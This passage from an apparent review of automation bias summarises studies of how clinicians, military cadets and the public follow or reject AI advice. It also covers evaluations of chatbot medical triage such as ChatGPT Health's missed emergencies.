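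Training should also reduce deference if people defer because they do not realise the system makes mistakes. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors for three patients.

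About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3%. The first group's preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages appear to cover all six patients, so the drop was probably larger for the three with faulty advice.

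Knowing that chatbots make mistakes did not fully protect these physicians. But all of them had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT.

Doctors do not always defer to software, even when they should. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it would have scored much higher if they had deferred to it.

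### Advice from machines and from people

People might follow an AI system because it is a machine, or because they tend to follow advice from anyone. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, separated these possibilities by changing only the label on the advice. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read such images less often. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two.

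Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they were still about as likely to be misled by it.

This is fairly strong evidence that people can follow bad advice without trusting machines. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run their two drug experiments with members of the public, without saying that AI had classified the patients, and found the same pattern.

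But software differs from a colleague in more than its label. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case before asking a colleague, and can then discuss it. Software may give its answer before the doctor has looked. The doctor may also have seen the software be right hundreds of times, and a label in a short experiment cannot reproduce that experience.

Gaube and colleagues also describe some doctors as especially susceptible. About 28% of the radiologists were wrong on both cases that came with inaccurate advice, and another 28% were right on both. But two cases are too few to sort people into types. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, about a quarter would get both wrong and another quarter would get both right. Most of the apparent difference between radiologists could therefore be luck.

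### Sharing responsibility

Skitka's idea that people feel less responsible for a task they share with a computer could apply to recommendations too. A doctor might think that ordering a biopsy is not entirely their own decision if the software recommended it.

The closest evidence comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in which breast imaging trainees classified cases and chose what to do next using cancer risk estimates from a language model. The estimates were correct in half of the 300 assessments and deliberately wrong in the other half. Trainees' classifications were correct in 72.7% of assessments with a correct estimate and 62.0% of those with a wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.060). The difference was larger for decisions about what to do next, which were correct in 84.0% and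 67.3% of assessments, respectively.

When trainees classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose a next step that followed the estimate 19.4% of the time. The researchers call this delegation. Neither anchoring on a wrong classification nor failing to look at the case explains these choices, because the trainees had read the case properly.

Other explanations besides shared responsibility remain. In one benign case, the wrong estimate was an intermediate risk of cancer. A trainee could be fairly sure the patient was healthy and still order a test to be safe. They might also worry about being blamed for ignoring a warning, which would mean they felt more responsible rather than less.

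The X-ray experiment gives a small reason to doubt that shared responsibility has a large effect. A radiologist who gives bad advice can take some of the blame, but software cannot. If that mattered much, doctors would have followed the advice more readily when they thought it came from a radiologist, but they did not do so to any significant degree. But the experiment was online, so nobody could be harmed or blamed. A proper test would keep the advice the same and change who had to answer for the result.

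### Avoiding the effort of disproof

Accepting a recommendation is usually easier than showing that it is wrong. A doctor who doubts one has to look again, think of alternatives and perhaps explain the disagreement. People might therefore accept advice without trusting it much.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found this combination in a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant read 21 short patient descriptions, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

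Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations lower, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of 748 (50%). They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%), counting 50 missing answers as rejections, as the researchers did. Overall, they were right about 66% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have been right only 48% of the time, so they were using some judgement.

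Trust also declined as participants went through one of the two sets of cases. In the other set it stayed about the same, although participants kept learning that the AI was wrong about half the time.

Choudhury and colleagues mention saved effort, plausible advice and difficulty verifying it as possible reasons for the high acceptance rate, but they did not test these separately. Rejecting a recommendation took no more clicks than accepting it, and participants did not have to supply their own diagnosis, so the effort would have been in working out whether the recommendation was wrong. Some nurses may not have had the training to do that, however hard they tried. The averages also do not show whether people accepted the particular recommendations they doubted.

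If people follow wrong advice because checking it takes effort, an easier check should reduce errors. In a later phase of the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, the same six radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. When altered advice came first, they followed it in 17.8% of cases, down from 36.1% without heatmaps. The heatmaps may have made it easier to see that those areas contained nothing suspicious. But the radiologists had already completed the phase without heatmaps, so practice might account for some of the improvement.

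Eye movements are a more direct measure of effort. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers looked at 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these images slightly less.

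When the AI wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, readers still did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of these cases instead of 21%. The software marked every area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so a low score may have reassured readers that cancer was unlikely. In one normal case with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the AI and only two did with it.

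The eye-tracking data do not show clearly whether readers put less effort into checking wrong marks. In one type of case, the average time their eyes rested on one spot fell very slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this drop for cancers the AI missed, while the researchers' conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports it for healthy cases with wrong marks.

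Wrong AI marks can cause false alarms in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans with and without AI. Among scans that the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without its help but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the experiment includes the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. The results also suggest that the willingness to question a suggestion and the skill to disprove it both matter.

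### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers planted many more errors in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Did participants also work without advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%), after ten correct ratings | No |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 30% deliberately altered | Yes |
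| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 (50%) in the group with errors | No |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 (52%) | No |

A study exaggerates how many mistakes people will make in practice if its software is wrong more often than the software they use at work. Suppose doctors follow a third of the wrong advice they get. They will make 10 mistakes if the software is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, but only one if it is wrong in 3 of 100.

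But people may follow a larger share of wrong advice in practice. Doctors who rarely see an error have less reason to be careful, and might follow two thirds of the wrong advice instead of one third. They would then make two mistakes per 100 cases, still far fewer than 10, although they would be twice as likely to miss each error. Experiments with frequent errors can therefore overstate the total harm and understate how badly people check.

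Simulated systems add other distortions. Participants have no patient to worry about and may assume the researchers are showing them a good system. Dratsch and colleagues encouraged that assumption by starting with ten correct ratings. Doctors in a clinic can look up a patient's history, order another test or ask someone, which should help them catch errors, but they may have less time than people in an experiment. It is hard to say which difference matters most.

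The results also depend on which errors a study uses. Pesapane and colleagues moved each altered recommendation by only one category to keep it plausible. A system's real errors may be more obvious, or may occur in cases that doctors would get wrong on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a "signal", which suggests a hypothesis to test but does not establish an effect.

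Some researchers have used a real model's advice without planting errors. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), junior physicians used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to classify fatty deposits in neck arteries from written reports. Of their 800 readings, 33 (4.1%) were correct without the model and wrong with it. Most of these were borderline cases or had ambiguous reports. With the model, the physicians' most common error fell from 88 readings to 21. The 4.1% is a share of all readings, including those where the model gave good advice, so it can't be compared with the rates at which people followed planted errors, but it gives a better idea of how often a useful system might turn a right answer into a wrong one.

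Software errors that researchers didn't plant can also harm patients. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity that machines often interpret automatically. Clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. Some clinicians might have misread the same recordings without a machine.

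## Conditions that raise or lower over-reliance

The same wrong advice misleads some people much more than others. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it misled inexperienced radiologists more often than very experienced ones. Studies of how workload, time pressure, attitudes to AI and several other conditions affect over-reliance often have conflicting results.

Part of the conflict arises because a condition can change how willing people are to accept any advice, or how well they tell right advice from wrong. People who only become more suspicious will reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, so their over-reliance falls and their under-reliance rises. To reduce both, they have to judge the advice better.

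### Expertise and self-confidence

Experience in the task is the best-supported protection against over-reliance. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and found broad agreement on this. In one experiment, by Bond and colleagues, 30 doctors read electrocardiograms. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows (doctors training as heart specialists) and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. In another, by Kücking and colleagues, 210 nurses and physicians assessed wounds. Those who diagnosed better on their own, or who had training in wound care, were less likely to agree with false recommendations.

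Seniority alone may not prevent over-reliance. Romeo and Conti also describe an experiment in which 150 senior executives relied too much on AI advice about research investments because it seemed objective. Years of work experience only roughly indicate whether someone can judge a particular case.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Five of the studies found that experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts, and five found no clear difference. AI improved performance about equally for both groups in nine studies, more for non-experts in six, and more for experts in two. These mixed results make some sense because experts who ignore advice lose less when it is wrong but also gain less when it is right, so the net effect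 depends on how good the software is compared with them.

Self-confidence has a similar effect, but only if it comes before the advice. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, staff who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, as did those with more experience. Staff who were more confident when they had the AI's help relied on it more, but that confidence may result from following the advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with a chatbot. Their confidence rose even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

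Confidence also has to reflect skill. In the electrocardiogram experiment it predicted accuracy among the cardiology fellows but not among the other doctors.

### West Point cadets and the public

Training might protect people in the same way as experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

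Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%). Both trial totals include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain the gap. The cadets did know more about AI, but neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted errors once the researchers controlled for group. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. Practice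 scores did not explain the gap either, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The cadets were harder to mislead than the public, but it is unclear how much of this was due to their training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar, and the cadets earned course credit for taking part.

The cadets were also more influenced than the public by what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. Taking account of testing is generally sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right.

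### Difficulty of checking and effort of correcting

Even careful people accept wrong outputs if they cannot spot the error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions and said whether the figure proposed for each was correct. The researchers scored the last seven answers, and four of those seven figures were wrong.

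Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the task's definitions, although these definitions appeared on every screen. Only 21% recognised that the figure in another table was right, which required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from electricity. The difficulty of checking therefore led people both to accept wrong outputs and to reject a right one. Each kind of error appeared in very few tables, so the percentages partly reflect which tables the researchers chose.

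Beck and colleagues also varied the effort of disagreeing with the AI. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, though the researchers describe this tendency as weak.

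A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been trying as hard as they could. If they did not understand the definitions, more motivation would not have helped much.

### Workload and time pressure

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arose when people had several tasks competing for their attention. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, however, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions led the medical students to make more automation bias errors.

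A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera offers a possible explanation. According to Romeo and Conti, it concluded that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task, and that the mental load of checking the software matters more than the number of tasks. The complicated prescriptions may have given the students more to think about without making the alerts harder to check. Romeo and Conti found support for the importance of mental load in newer experiments with AI, but some of these were small, including one with 23 participants.

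Tiredness may also increase over-reliance. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the end of a shift among the conditions in which clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors, along with doing several tasks at once and using a system that is usually reliable.

The pathology experiment did not fully support the expectation that time pressure makes people check less. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Participants gave up a correct first assessment for wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time. An assessment counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for genetic testing.

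The countdown did make participants rely more on the AI in general. Their average score on a variant of the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. When they gave up a correct assessment, their new estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference in severity could easily be due to chance.

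The extra reliance may have been reasonable. AI reduced the average error across all images by 1.9 points without a countdown (from 13.6 to 11.7) and by 3.1 points with one (from 15.3 to 12.2), although the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. Jackson and colleagues describe another study in which time limits made clinicians' unaided diagnoses worse, but those who relied on AI did as well as clinicians without time limits.

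The stage at which people are short of time may also matter. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues that Romeo and Conti reviewed, 40 people first looked at a problem alone and then saw an AI's answer. Having less time after seeing the answer moved them closer to it, while having more time beforehand made them trust their own judgement. People resisted the AI's answer better in a spatial reasoning task than when estimating how many objects they saw.

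A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from a long queue of cases and people can choose which ones to hurry.

### Past reliability and rare errors

People have good reason to check a reliable system less, but they may check it too little. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

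A short run of good or bad outputs does not reliably have this effect. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this did not change how people treated the next seven. Choudhury and colleagues began with four correct recommendations, confirming to participants after each one that it was correct. When the fifth was wrong, 28 of the 68 nurses and physicians (41%) accepted it, compared with 50% for wrong recommendations overall. But in an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

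Part of the disagreement may come from whether people notice the early errors. A wrong figure that looks right doesn't lower a user's opinion of the software. Three or four cases are also few compared with the hundreds a clinician might see in a month.

We have less evidence on how people respond when errors are truly rare, because each participant would have to work through many cases to meet even a few. Only one of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed followed how clinicians' decisions with AI changed over time. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report that automation bias is especially pronounced in ambiguous cases and for uncommon conditions. But this doesn't show how people respond to rare errors, because software can be wrong often about a disease that few patients have.

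### Attitudes to AI

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more of the AI's errors and were less accurate overall. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. However, sceptics rejected more correct figures.

Scepticism improved accuracy partly because the AI was wrong in four of the seven cases. Suppose sceptics are 5 percentage points more likely than other people to reject any output, whether it is right or wrong. If 57 of 100 outputs are wrong, they will catch about 2.9 more errors and reject about 2.2 more correct outputs, a small net gain. If only 5 are wrong, they will catch 0.25 more errors and reject 4.75 more correct outputs. The sceptics would then be less accurate than other people, though their scepticism could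 still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection.

Jackson and colleagues report that clinicians' attitudes to AI predicted acceptance of its advice in 10 of 11 studies. None of the 11 tested whether attitudes affected performance. In one of them, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions. According to Romeo and Conti, trust explained up to 24.1% of the variation in reliance, whether or not the reliance was appropriate. A general tendency to trust technology mattered mainly because it increased trust in the particular system.

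Not every study finds that people with more favorable attitudes to automation follow it more. In the drug experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians followed the AI's classification about equally closely whatever they thought of AI. In a financial decision experiment reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people who trusted the adviser in that situation followed it more, but people with a stronger general tendency to trust followed it less. Trust in the specific system therefore seems to predict reliance better than general attitudes to technology do.

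### When people reject good advice

Under-reliance can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Their own experiment seems to overstate how much more often people reject right advice than accept wrong advice. The researchers counted algorithm aversion in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets', but these figures seem to include people who already agreed with the AI. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four ninths of all rounds, which would make about 1,560 trials with advice. The public's 1,592 trials must therefore be roughly all of those with AI advice, not just those in which the advice contradicted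 the first answer. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone who was right, received right advice and kept the same answer apparently counted as averse.

If about half of the advice was right, the public "rejected" around 90% of it by this count. That is hard to believe, because they identified about half of the aircraft correctly on their own. The experiment therefore doesn't show which mistake was more common.

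The dermatologists are a better example of under-reliance. Choudhury and colleagues report that the dermatologists relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, but mostly kept their own answers. In Choudhury's own experiment, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. One likely reason for the difference is that the dermatologists were specialists judging familiar kinds of images, while most of Choudhury's participants were nurses judging written diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues also cite hospital systems that did not improve patients' outcomes because clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement.

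The same person can rely too much on some advice and too little on other advice. Romeo and Conti discuss three studies in which people mainly accepted recommendations that fitted what they already believed. In one, participants deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts were more likely to act on a low algorithmic score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name.

Knowing more about AI may not steadily reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. In Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults, from which the 702 members of the public came, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, people who knew a moderate amount relied on it most, and those who knew the most had the best balance. A little knowledge may make people more confident in AI before they learn where it fails.

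### Why the rates differ so much

Rates of 7% or 9% look tiny beside those in the mammogram experiment, but the researchers counted different things:

| Experiment | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | All wrong ratings, as a share of cases with wrong advice | 55–80%, depending on experience |
| Pesapane and colleagues, advice after the first rating | Correct ratings given up, as a share of cases with wrong advice | 34% |
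| Kahn and colleagues | Switches to a wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice | 18% (public), 8% (cadets) |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same switches, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9% (public), 4% (cadets) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct assessments given up, as a share of all readings with AI | 7% |

The mammogram figures include mistakes that radiologists would have made without advice. The pathology figure excludes those mistakes and is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right. The 7% would probably have been higher if the AI had been wrong more often, even with equally careful participants.

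Some of the remaining gap probably reflects how easily people could check the advice. In the aircraft task, they could compare three visible features with a guide. Radiologists choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories have no guide that settles the choice. The pathology staff and Kahn's participants also worked out their own answer before seeing the advice, while Dratsch's radiologists saw the advice from the start. The order is unlikely to explain everything, since it made little difference in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues.

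How a study introduces errors also matters. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct ratings, while Kahn and colleagues mixed right and wrong advice from the start. Rosbach and colleagues used a real model, whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and far off for many of the others, so some of its errors may have been easy to see.

Romeo and Conti found no clear effect of risk on automation bias, and they note that people over-rely on algorithms even for trivial consumer choices. But experiments can only simulate high stakes, so this is weak evidence of how a doctor would behave with a real patient.

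### Which factors hold across settings

Goddard and colleagues' review found that experience and confidence protect against automation bias, and that a tendency to trust is its strongest driver. It also listed workload, complexity and time pressure as conditions that make the bias worse. Later research supports the finding on experience more strongly than the others. Reviews by Lyell and Coiera and by Romeo and Conti both add the difficulty of checking the software's output, which could explain some of the conflicting results on workload.

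The evidence from medicine is limited, despite the number of studies. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and only two measured agreement with wrong advice. The others mostly measured performance, attitudes or agreement with advice in general, and these measures don't distinguish over-reliance from sensible use of good advice.

| Factor | Effect on over-reliance | Strength of evidence |
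|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the task | Lowers it, but experts still make errors | Fairly strong, across several fields |
| Confidence before seeing advice | Lowers it if the confidence reflects skill | Moderate |
| Difficulty of checking | Raises it, and can raise under-reliance too | Moderate to strong |
| Effort of rejecting advice | Raises it slightly | One large experiment |
| Workload | Probably raises it when it makes checking harder | Mixed |
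| Time pressure | Raises reliance in general, with an unclear effect on errors | Mixed |
| Good past reliability | Raises it after long use, less clearly after a few cases | Moderate |
| Rarity of errors | Probably raises the share of errors that people miss | Weak and indirect |
| Favourable attitudes to AI | Usually raise it | Moderate, mostly from correlations |
| Knowledge of AI | May raise it at first and lower it later | Weak |

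## When the public asks chatbots and symptom checkers about health

Most people who ask a chatbot or an online symptom checker about their health lack the experience that helps professionals notice wrong advice. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) points out that lay users have no training in interpreting symptoms, weighing one diagnosis against another, or judging whether an answer fits their case. Usually nobody else sees what a chatbot told someone at home either, whereas two radiologists may look at the same mammogram.

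This makes q, the chance that a check would catch an error, very small in the checking rule. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in the starting case, the expected benefit of a check falls from 4 to 1, which is less than the cost of 3. Thinking the answer over is hardly worth the trouble, even though the user bears the loss if it is wrong. Asking a doctor would be a much better check, but it costs much more, and people often turn to a chatbot to find out whether they need a doctor at all.

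In a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF (cited in *CARE-Bench*, 2026), 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41%, or about one in eight of all US adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) probably overstates how many people used ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It states that about 40 million people a day were using the tool within weeks of its release. But according to the news report *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, OpenAI had opened it only to a small group of early users, and not in the EU, Switzerland or the UK. The 40 million probably includes everyone who asked ordinary ChatGPT about health.

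### One consultation, step by step

Imagine a man with asthma who is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. He asks a chatbot whether he should go to hospital. Something can go wrong at every step:

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| He notices his symptoms | He thinks the tight chest is just a cold |
| He describes them | He mentions the wheezing but not the four doses |
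| The chatbot answers | It recommends seeing a doctor in a day or two |
| He reads the answer | He remembers the reassuring part and misses the warning signs |
| He acts | He means to go to hospital but waits until morning |

Only some of these errors involve automation bias. If the chatbot gives bad advice and he accepts it without considering whether he feels too ill to wait, he has relied on it too much. Leaving out the four doses or misunderstanding a good answer is a communication problem. Trusting the chatbot less would not help much with that, and might make him reject good advice.

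Small failures at each step add up. Suppose that users report the important facts in 80% of consultations, that the chatbot then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and that users understand and follow 80% of this advice. All three steps succeed in 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 61% of consultations. A perfect chatbot would raise this only to 64%. Testing the chatbot on complete, well-written cases would measure only the 95%. To find out whether it helps people, researchers have to give the same cases to the chatbot alone, to people using it, and to people without it.

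*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled research in which people under-reported their symptoms and misapplied advice even when it was correct. In a randomised study reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), physicians, too, often left appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4 out of their plans.

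### How the answer depends on what the user reports

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Half of the cases gave only symptoms and history, while the others added findings that most people at home don't have, such as blood tests or vital signs. ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency 77.9% of the time with these findings and 54.6% of the time without them.

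One pair of cases concerned a 24-year-old with a sore throat. When the description included a negative strep test and a normal blood count, ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home in all 16 versions. Without the test results, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16. The researchers counted that recommendation as a mistake, though some caution seems reasonable when nobody has ruled out strep.

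Extra information could also make the responses worse. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions, but it appeared in none when the same description included normal blood results, which had no bearing on the danger.

Users may also pass on other people's opinions. In borderline cases, where physicians considered two levels of urgency acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13%) if friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 8 of 240 (3%) otherwise. The paper's abstract describes the majority of shifts as towards less urgent care, but the majority was 21 of 40. Of the 32 shifted recommendations, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

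### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, the test's best-known result. It told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses. In 83 of 128 responses about problems that people could treat at home, it recommended more care than necessary, usually a scheduled appointment and never an emergency department visit.

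The 52% comes from only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. But in a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it under-triaged nobody. The test therefore shows that ChatGPT Health can miss emergencies that are still developing, but the 52% does not apply to emergencies in general.

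In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the test's format also affected the result. The original instructions required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. The researchers gave the same emergencies to six general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

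| Description of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |

The scoring made the free-text answers look much worse than they were. Many told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared. The scale had nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so this advice counted as under-triage. A clinician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their rates come from only four case descriptions.

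Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the chatbot did not know, such as the patient's blood sugar. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reasonably object that the test treats the chatbot's first reply as its final answer, but some users may do the same. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who measures their ketones, but it is much less useful to someone who has no test strips and doesn't write back.

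### Tests of newer models

Later tests found fewer missed emergencies, though rates still varied. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six systems 50 Chinese-language cases about the urinary tract and male genitals. One system was Ant Afu, part of a consumer health service.

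| Test | System | Date | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | July 2026 | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | July 2026 | 22% |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, Ant Afu | August 2026 | 0% |
| Cai and colleagues | Kimi 3.0 | August 2026 | 1% |
| Cai and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 7% |

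The urology results may be better partly because the task was easier. The cases were fairly complete, and the systems had to choose between only three levels of urgency. A program that sent everybody to hospital would catch every emergency, so a useful system must also recognise when people can stay at home. The systems correctly recommended this in 52% to 88% of responses where staying at home was enough. Two urologists found dangerous errors in 3.1% of the 900 responses, including some unsafe instructions for self-treatment.

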